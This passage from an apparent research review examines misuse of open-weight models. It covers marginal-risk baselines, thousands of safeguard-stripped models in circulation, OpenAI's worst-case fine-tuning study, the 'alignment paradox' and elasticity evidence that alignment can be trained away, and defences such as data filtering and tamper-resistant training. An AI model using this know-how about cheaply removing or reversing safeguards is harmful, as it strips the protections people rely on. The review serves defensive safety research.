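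Language models have improved a great deal, and the 2024 conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests that Anthropic published in September 2026 of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because it considered the model too dangerous, did so in 56. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the results are specific and the test had a clear standard of success. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and they expected people to repeat the analysis as models improved.

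### The choice of baseline

GLM-5.3 also shows how much the answer depends on which model it is compared with. It was slightly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, so it did not extend what AI could do, but attackers could not download Mythos Preview. In another of Anthropic's tests, of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4% of the time, while its open predecessor, GLM-5.2, never did. GLM-5.3 therefore added an ability that the open model people already had lacked, though it was not yet reliable.

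*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that developers tend to confuse. A pre-AI baseline is the world without modern AI systems, where people have search engines and textbooks. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent in which one they use, and switching to the post-AI baseline can hide a growing danger, because developers then compare each new model with a slightly more dangerous predecessor. If every release raises the risk by 5% over the last, ten releases raise it by 63%, even though no single increase looks alarming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog in slowly heated water, and Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up.

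*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates, but warns that if companies use one another as the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

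According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies have since adopted safety policies that let them weaken their own protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for including such a provision in the third version of its framework.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* goes further, arguing that the concept of marginal risk itself excuses unacceptable risks. One commenter replied that there are only three to ten leading developers, so the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That is true if the risks add up, but not if several developers could each cause the same disaster. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing it. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%,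 and with only two developers it would still be 96%. Each developer could then say that it adds only about three percentage points, even though its own conduct is extremely dangerous.

Marginal risk is still a useful idea, because without a baseline one would have to blame a paper on constrained alignment for everything people do with open models. A fair baseline for decisions about such a paper is the models and methods available the day before it came out, provided that somebody also tracks the total risk, which matters for decisions about releasing models or building defences.

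### Who would gain

A new training method is of no direct use to people who can't train a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups by their resources. Ordinary users run models without altering the weights. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, and professional teams can do so more thoroughly. The fourth group consists of organisations with expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of a model's developer. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai.

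They stress that the groups affect one another, since ordinary users can download what a professional team has modified. So more people could use a model made with a constrained method than could use the method itself. But ordinary users can only run models that fit on their computers, and Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial hardware and expertise. For those models, they expect misuse mainly from well-resourced actors.

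A well-resourced actor could presumably choose among many training methods and would depend least on any single paper. A small group with one rented machine might benefit more from a cheap, well-documented method, but it would be working with smaller models. This suggests that the people who would gain most from the method do not have the most dangerous models, though the difference in danger may shrink as small models improve.

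Analysts know less about potential attackers than about the models they might use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes profiling attackers more systematically as an underexplored part of testing. A developer may measure precisely how well a model answers questions about viruses but have only a rough idea of who would ask them or what else that person would need.

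Defences outside the model matter too. Tse and colleagues call these societal resilience, and argue that whether a model is acceptable can depend on how good a society's defences are. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying, whichever model the customers used, but people who receive abusive messages have much less protection.

### Modified models already in circulation

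Bengio and colleagues report that further training can weaken the safeguards of open-weight models. Many people have already modified models this way and published them, so someone who wants to misuse a model often doesn't have to train anything.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 modified models, about 1.7% of the total, among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The number of new modified models per month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The modified models averaged 15,461 downloads each, and Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as violating its content policy.

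Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and another 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Because the copies are in different accounts and on different sites, taking down an original doesn't remove the model from circulation. An AI classifier sorted the models, so the figures will contain some errors. They also can't be added to those in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, because the two counts overlap.

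10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend modified models. It classed 411 of these, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots made up 37% of all the applications. A large supply of modified models doesn't mean that people use them all for harm, because there are ordinary reasons to want a model that refuses less, such as writing violent fiction or testing the security of one's own systems.

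These counts exclude private models, and neither downloads nor applications measure harm. An automated program may download the same model many times, and one competent fraudster could do more damage than many curious hobbyists. But the counts do show that somebody who wants a model with weak safeguards can already choose from thousands. An unusual training method would have to produce a better model than those to add much to existing misuse.

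### Helpful-only models

Developers also make models without safeguards to use in their own tests. These are called helpful-only models because they are meant to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. If a model refuses to answer a question about biological weapons, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused them all.

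The helpful-only version is a sensible testing tool because it shows what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. It also shows that developers don't need any of the constrained methods to make a model that answers harmful requests and stays capable. They already make such versions but keep them private.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Outsiders can make a helpful-only version of an open-weight model, and they can also train it to be better at something dangerous. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous such training could make it, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training technology to make versions of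 the larger gpt-oss model that were as capable as they could get them in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

They compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. The results were:

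| Area | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Cybersecurity | Worse on every test | Not compared |

OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the modified model did not reach the High level.

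Wallace and colleagues strengthened gpt-oss but tested the other open models as released, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. However, the limits they found may be too low, because they had relatively little specialised training data and used simple tools. Most of their biology tests were harmless substitutes for the steps an attacker would find difficult. They also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without a clear jump in any one of them.

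The study measured what a modified model could do rather than what a particular training method adds, so it provides no direct evidence about constrained alignment. Its cybersecurity results are also dated. In August 2025, none of the models, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 was finding unknown flaws in a popular browser with less than an hour of a researcher's attention.

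### Comparable tests since then

Testing modified versions of a model has become standard advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing the harm that open-weight models could do after malicious retraining. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step before release.

Other developers have published assessments of open-weight models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of the model's biological and chemical knowledge and its ability to plan experiments, and concludes that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. It acknowledges that the tests don't cover every ability that might help an attacker. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company assessed its open-weight Inkling models. The company considers both the model and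 whether the outside world is ready for it, and favours releasing models in stages.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 come closest to a 2026 counterpart in cybersecurity, although Anthropic competes with the model's developer and ran the tests after the weights were public. Vonk adds that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200. Someone who can afford to run a model that large can presumably afford that too.

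### Whether usefulness survives

Published evidence suggests that weakening a model's safeguards can do little damage to its other abilities. Wallace and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A method that preserved these abilities may therefore help an attacker less than it would if the damage were severe. The model that *Alignment Pretraining* trained on documents about misbehaving AI doesn't show whether removing safeguards damages other abilities, because its training removed none.

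Results for small models are similar. In Kim and colleagues' XSTest comparison, the helpfulness-only model answered most of the unsafe prompts and refused no harmless ones. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards grows with model size. The gap grows because a larger model has more abilities for the safeguards to suppress.

But these measurements cover only part of what makes a model useful. GPQA's questions have definite answers, so it doesn't test whether a model writes a convincing letter, keeps to a plan for several hours, or invents facts when it doesn't know something. Wallace and colleagues list the rate of invented facts among the differences their tests might have missed. They also had a leading company's training technology, so their success doesn't show that the typical modified model on Hugging Face works as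 well as the original.

Small losses in accuracy could matter more in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it finishes the whole task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 13%. A one-point drop that might look like noise on a benchmark of separate questions would make the model much less useful as an agent if it occurred at every step.

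The result also depends on the prompts, as it does for safety-trained models. Testing whether the modified model is still useful requires ordinary tasks that the original model would also have attempted.

### Why a constrained method might add little

*Alignment Pretraining* says that anyone who wanted a misaligned model could get one "through simpler means" than its technique. It also reports a rare test of an alignment method used in reverse. Training on documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on one set of questions. Training on documents about misbehaving AI raised it only to 51% on that set and made no difference on a second. This shows that a technique can work much better in one direction than in the other, but we can't use it to predict how SACPO or SafeDPO would behave, because this method works on pre-training data and has no safety constraint.

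There is a strong case that a repurposed method would add little for someone who wants a model that refuses nothing. Simple methods already bring refusals close to zero with little measured loss of ability, so there isn't much left to improve. Such a person also has no use for a method that holds safety at a chosen level. Cost isn't much of an obstacle to using existing methods either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200.

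*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closed models have the same weakness as open-weight models wherever the provider lets customers train them, so restricting open weights would close only one route to misuse. This argument became less persuasive after OpenAI limited its self-serve fine-tuning in 2026, because a provider can withdraw a service but can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

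An easier method might not lead to more use, either. Removing safeguards became much simpler in late 2025, and the number of new original models counted by 10a Labs rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But new applications had already begun to multiply in mid-2025, when modified models became easier to run rather than easier to make. More modified models might therefore change little, because application developers already have more than they use.

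### Why it might matter later

The opposing argument is that thousands of mediocre models are a poor substitute for one that works as well as the original, especially if the original can find unknown flaws in a browser. If simple methods turn out to make strong agents less reliable, a method that avoided this damage would add something the current supply lacks. It would also become more valuable as open models improve, because there would be more usefulness to preserve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

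Cost could matter for the same reason. A cheaper method lets someone try many versions and keep the best, even if it saves only a few hundred dollars on each training run. The SafeDPO and BSO runs are short enough to allow this for small models, but runs may not be as short for a model the size of GLM-5.3.

A constrained method might also add more to misuse by people who want to change a model selectively. A government that wants a chatbot to avoid certain subjects and remain popular needs to keep the rest of its behaviour intact, and the thousands of models without safeguards don't help it do that. The baseline for this kind of misuse is instead the system prompts, filters and older preference training that Ball and Hackemann describe, which are already cheap. A constrained method would offer a censor little new unless it were less noticeable or harder to evade than these.

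On present evidence, a repurposed method seems to add little risk when someone only wants a model that refuses less. The added risk is uncertain for selective changes and for long tasks with the strongest open models. The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of how well models do ordinary work, including long tasks, after losing the same amount of safety through different methods. Wachi and colleagues didn't attempt this comparison, and the results described earlier for constrained methods all come from small models.

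Wachi and colleagues' warning cites no documented case of someone using a constrained method to make a model less safe. Such a case would be stronger evidence that the concern is practical. The counts of modified models are unlikely to reveal one, because 10a Labs groups ordinary preference training with other kinds of retraining and has no separate category for constrained methods. People who publish modified models also don't have to explain how they made them.

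## Does better alignment make a model easier to misalign?

Wachi and colleagues worried that people could misuse an alignment method. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) suggest more broadly that successful alignment may itself help an adversary, whichever method the developer used. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published the article as an opinion column in March 2025. West and Aydin use "misalign" to mean realigning a model with opposing values, and they take no position on whose values are right.

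### The argument in steps

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can't learn what is good without learning what is bad, so alignment training sharpens its distinction between the two.
2. Once a model separates good from bad cleanly, and keeps that contrast apart from everything else it has learned, it may be easier to reverse its behaviour along the contrast and leave the rest unchanged.
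3. So the better aligned a model is, the easier it may be to misalign.

West and Aydin call the reversal "sign-inversion". The GPT-2 accident, in which a flipped sign produced fluent text with the wrong sentiment, was a reversal of this kind, but it happened during training, whereas West and Aydin have in mind someone reversing a model after training. Constrained alignment makes the premises seem natural because its developers score safety separately from helpfulness, but separate scores during training don't guarantee that the trained model keeps the two qualities separate internally.

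West and Aydin argue that someone could misalign a model through its internal states, its prompts or its outputs. The internal states are lists of numbers that a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. The states that precede a pro-Putin answer differ in a consistent way from those that precede a neutral one, and West and Aydin expect better alignment to make such differences clearer. Most people can't access the internal states of a commercial model, but they can try to use prompts to make it adopt a bad persona. They could also have a second model rewrite its outputs to express other values. For example, an autocratic state without the resources to train its own chatbot could run a website that passes questions to a foreign chatbot and edits the replies.

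The argument applies least well to rewriting outputs. The original model stays aligned, and its answers are worth editing mostly because of their quality. West and Aydin argue that a better-aligned model would also help someone build a better editor, but they don't measure this.

### Does separation grow with alignment?

West and Aydin describe their three examples as sketches and ask other researchers to formalise the paradox and study it systematically. For evidence they point to Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, who treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. In this theory, the length of prompt that is enough to bring out the bad part is roughly

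$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the bad part in the mixture, and $\beta$ measures how distinguishable the bad part is from the good part. Alignment makes the adversary's task harder when it shrinks $\alpha$ but easier when it raises $\beta$.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as high in an aligned version of Llama 2 as in a model with pre-training only. If that figure is right, alignment training that starts with a bad share of one in ten has to cut it to one in 100,000 just to leave the adversary no better off. It is unknown whether real alignment training cuts the share by more or less than this, and Wolf and colleagues leave the idea that it makes bad behaviour more accessible as an "open conjecture". They tested only two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and used specially trained models as stand-ins for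 the bad part because nobody can extract it directly. They also observe that pre-trained models take little effort to provoke, so in their work the pre-trained model was easier to misalign than the aligned one, even though its distinction between good and bad behaviour was blurrier.

Later studies mostly measure separation by how well a model's internal states distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports scores of 0.907 to 0.944 for models with no alignment training and 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned versions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the separation therefore comes from pre-training, so if a sharp distinction between good and bad is dangerous, a developer can't avoid the danger by skipping alignment.

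Models that separate safe and unsafe inputs more clearly also tend to be safer. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that stronger safety training increases this separation, and that amplifying the training's changes to the weights can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that when further training weakened a model's safety, the separation also shrank. These results contradict the simplest version of the paradox, in which more separation means more vulnerability. The paradox could still hold for an adversary who alters the model's internal states, because jailbreak tests only cover attacks through prompts.

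Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pre-trained models with 1.7 billion weights and added safety material, such as refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text, from the start, after 20% of the training data, after 60%, or never. Models that received the material earlier separated safe from harmful text more cleanly. But with ordinary text generation, the safest models after pre-training were those that started receiving it at 20% or 60%, and the least safe were those that never received it.

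This gives the paradox a little support, since the models with the sharpest distinction weren't the safest. But if the paradox held, the models without safety material should have done well, and they did worst. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a sharper distinction. Sam and colleagues found that a clear distinction can help defenders too. The earliest start worked best when they generated text with a method that discards continuations the model itself flags as probably harmful.

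The second premise requires that someone can change a model's values without affecting anything else. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) casts doubt on this. In five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, it found no part of the weights that served safety alone, and the changes most closely tied to safety amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. A classifier can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in such a model, because it can recognise the difference even if the model doesn't store it separately.

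### Is separation what holds adversaries back?

Even if alignment sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad, that helps an adversary only if a blurred distinction is currently an obstacle. For open-weight models, it doesn't seem to be. Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its benchmark scores, and thousands of modified models are already in circulation. For closed models, the main obstacles are that outsiders can't reach the internal states and that the provider can filter and monitor use, neither of which depends on how the model represents good and bad.

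The paradox could matter more for selective changes, such as making a chatbot argue for one side without making it less competent, as in West and Aydin's political examples. To test the paradox properly, researchers would align copies of one model to different degrees, try equally hard to reverse each copy's alignment, and measure how much the rest of its behaviour changed.

### Alignment as a thin layer

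Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Language Models Resist Alignment* to test a different explanation. They argue that alignment is fragile because it changes the pre-trained model only slightly, and that further training undoes it because pre-training used so much more data. They call this tendency to return to pre-trained behaviour "elasticity".

Their theory treats training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pre-training dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then trains on a little new data. Its fit to both older datasets gets worse. Up to a constant factor,

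$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \times \Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{align}}| \times \Delta_{\text{align}}$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the loss of fit to it. If the pre-training dataset is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment dataset deteriorates on the order of 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak spring a long way and the stiff one hardly at all.

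The proof assumes that all the datasets follow the same type of statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets at once, whereas developers train in stages, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally.

Ji and colleagues test two predictions. The first, "resistance", is that a model moves back towards its pre-trained behaviour more easily than it moves away. They saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Imitating the earlier version produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The two directions also used different texts, so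 the error may have been lower because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

The second prediction, "rebound", is that more deeply aligned models revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, then trained them on varying numbers of opposite examples. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster after a small amount of opposing data and ended up worse. The decline then slowed. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

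This is the best evidence that more alignment can make a model easier to misalign, but it doesn't show that West and Aydin's explanation is right. Ji and colleagues' theorem doesn't obviously explain the result either, because a larger alignment dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, which should stretch less. They argue that a heavily aligned model has moved further from its pre-trained state and so returns more quickly. Later research has adopted this idea. For example, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses it to explain why safety erodes during fine-tuning.

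The two accounts agree about how quickly a well-aligned model changes but differ on other points:

| | Alignment paradox | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| More thorough alignment after pre-training | Easier to reverse, because the distinction is sharper | Faster initial decline, because the model is further from its pre-trained state |
| Where the model ends up | Opposing values, with other behaviour intact | Close to its pre-trained behaviour |
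| Safety material in pre-training | Helps if it makes values harder to separate from skills | Helps, because safety becomes part of the larger dataset |

The slowing decline fits elasticity better, since a model moving towards opposing values would not be expected to slow down near its pre-trained behaviour. Ji and colleagues also reversed the order of training in the film review task, using bad examples first and good ones second, and again saw a rebound. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different theory, which predicts that both strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models become easier to reverse. It also found that earlier alignment leaves a trace after later training has weakened it, so a model learns to be safe faster the second time. If these results hold more widely, a misuser's changes may be as easy to reverse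 as the developer's.

Constrained alignment produces a shallow change almost by design, since it only reweights answers that the reference model could already give. But nobody has run the rebound experiment on SACPO or SafeDPO. Ji and colleagues tested rebound in sentiment on a model with 72 billion parameters, but tested rebound in safety only on models with 7 billion or fewer.

West and Aydin have since moved towards the thin-layer view. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), which they wrote with three colleagues, describes values added after pre-training as a mere "coating". They propose rewriting the training data as the experiences of a single character who learns facts and values together, so that values are harder to separate from skills. The proposal addresses both explanations, but the paper is another opinion article and reports no experiments.

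### When obedience is the problem

A misuser may not need to reverse a model's values if the model already does what it's told. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this argument in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a hypothetical AI superior to humans at virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI that is aligned in the narrow technical sense tries to do what its designers or users want, so it would help them dominate everyone else if they wanted to.

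The people whose goals an AI follows are its alignment target. Anyone outside that group has no protection, and even a member might use the system against the others. Common training methods add to the problem by making a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to a dangerous user. Training for harmlessness reduces this risk, but it has to withstand every attempt to get around it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also quote *Constitutional AI*, which acknowledges that its method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

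They nevertheless reject the claim that alignment must increase misuse. If the alignment target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it. Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to serve a would-be dictator. A system could also share its designers' present goals without adopting whatever goals they have later. Such a system would make long schemes harder to carry out, but it could become misaligned as people's goals changed.

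Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that these possibilities are less reassuring in practice. Someone with access to a model's weights can retrain it for a narrower alignment target, however broad the original was. Some safety research also tries to make systems accept correction, and a system that accepts it from anyone in charge will do so even when the wrong person is in charge. They conclude that some current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative.

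They recommend more research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour stable instead of giving people finer control over it, and on ways to contain AI systems that aren't aligned. They think good governance is essential, because measures such as independent risk assessments and less competitive pressure could reduce both misuse and misalignment. They also want alignment papers to include a short assessment of dual use, and safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by users. They think alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse, depending on how much it reduces the risk from misalignment.

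The tradeoff depends on what "better aligned" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers who worry about different threats have different ideals of alignment, which can conflict. A model that follows every instruction is well aligned by one standard and badly aligned by another. In constrained methods, raising the safety threshold can make a model less obedient, so the argument about obedience applies much more to training for helpfulness than to the safety constraint.

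### Would an unaligned model be any safer?

The strongest reply to both arguments is that withholding alignment wouldn't protect anyone. Someone who wants to misuse a model without safety training has no safeguards to remove. Alpaca-7B readily gave harmful answers until the Peking team trained it with Safe RLHF. Even if a determined person could undo that training entirely, most users would never try.

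On the elasticity account, a misuser who undoes alignment gets back roughly the model that existed before it, so alignment has done the public no harm. The paradox is more worrying only if reversing a model's alignment makes it worse than a model that was never aligned. West and Aydin do not compare the two, and that comparison is probably the most important evidence missing from their argument.

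Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would reply that catastrophic misuse seems extremely hard "without any previous alignment", because alignment makes an AI predictable and useful. This is partly true of a base model, which continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. But training for helpfulness fixes this, and anyone can do that training on today's open-weight models.

Their reply is stronger for the future systems they have in mind. Someone who stole an unaligned AGI might be unable to direct it at anything without an alignment method that worked on it, and published research could provide one. For current models, such methods are already public and easy to use, so a developer who left out safety training would mainly save misusers from having to remove it.

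## What could stop a model's safety from being trained away?

A developer can build protection into a model by keeping it from acquiring a dangerous ability or by suppressing the ability once the model has it. Refusal training only suppresses abilities, so a model trained on thousands of virology papers and then trained to refuse questions about them still retains much of their content. A developer can also control who trains the model.

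The difference between removing and suppressing matters especially for constrained alignment, which only reweights answers that the reference model could already give. A repurposed method could therefore make a suppressed answer common again, but it couldn't supply a fact the model had never learned unless the training examples contained it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that never reads about a subject stays ignorant of it. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, the team first removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

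A program searched every document for technical terms from a list and flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strict filter discarded all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small language model read those from the last part of pre-training and kept the ones it classed as harmless. The two-stage filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

The team tested what the models had learned using the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions are fairly harmless in themselves but require expertise that a weapons programme would also need. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side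 by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Earlier studies had undone such added safeguards within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. These results fit Ji and colleagues' idea of elasticity, which is that what a model learns in pre-training is the hardest to train away.

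Filtering left one large gap, because the models could still use information supplied in the prompt. Given a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as one would expect of an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search and combine far more documents than its user would ever read.

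The experiment has other limits. The models had no chat training, and they contained much less knowledge than a leading open model because the team stopped training when the unfiltered one scored 50% on the standard biology test. The team also removed many harmless documents to be sure of catching the dangerous ones, and standard tests may not measure everything the models lost as a result. The team tried training the models on false information about biological threats as well, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

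Results from industry are less encouraging. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that Wallace and colleagues found one form of data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering doesn't work equally well for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, and these weren't consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas being abusive or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model could pick up such tendencies from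 almost any text about people.

Casper and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wider evidence. Removing whole fields of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, but removing toxic text or a very narrow scientific topic does not. They leave open what happens when harmful and useful knowledge are hard to separate, as in cybersecurity, where defenders need to know how attacks work.

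Filtering would help most against a repurposed alignment method when the harm depends on rare expertise. It would do very little about scam letters and abusive messages, which any fluent model can write. Cybersecurity is the most worrying case because GLM-5.3 has shown what an open model can do there, and because a filter strict enough to reduce the harm would probably also make the model worse at fixing security flaws.

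### Does removing information guarantee anything?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question how much of the protection in *Deep Ignorance* came from the missing knowledge. Different sets of weights can define exactly the same model, giving identical answers to every prompt, and yet respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues converted the published models into such equivalent forms and then trained them briefly on the biology questions:

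| Model | Score on questions used in the training | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, in an equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, in a slower equivalent form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions when its weights were rewritten in an equivalent form. The unfiltered model, when rewritten in a form that learns more slowly, did worse on new questions than the published filtered model, even though its training data included the material that had been filtered out. The advantage of filtering in this test therefore depended on which weights were used to represent the same model.

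The paper also proves that no guarantee can be based on missing information alone. The proof constructs a very simple model that contains no information about a task but still learns it in a single step, because the rest of the model already suits the task. A filtered language model is somewhat similar because it keeps the general biology knowledge that would help it learn what was filtered out.

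Rosati and colleagues call the earlier result an artefact, but their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a model without the filtered knowledge need not be slow to acquire it. They trained for only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and ran each test three times. Even in its faster form, the filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions, though scores varied enough between runs that this gap could be due to chance. They accept that filtering can be useful.

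### Training safeguards to survive more training

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of development. Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that already exists. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known version, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer rehearses the attack. In each round, the algorithm simulates a short run of harmful retraining and measures how unsafe the result is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. A second term protects ordinary abilities. With the weight on that term set to 1, as in the experiments on weapons knowledge, the quantity to minimise is

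$$L_{\text{ability}}(\theta) + \lambda \times \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{unsafe}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack. $L_{\text{ability}}$ grows as the model loses ability, and $L_{\text{unsafe}}$ grows as the attacked model becomes less safe. The average is over different simulated attacks. The multiplier $\lambda$, which was 3 or 4, has the same role as in constrained alignment, except that this method measures safety after an attack instead of before.

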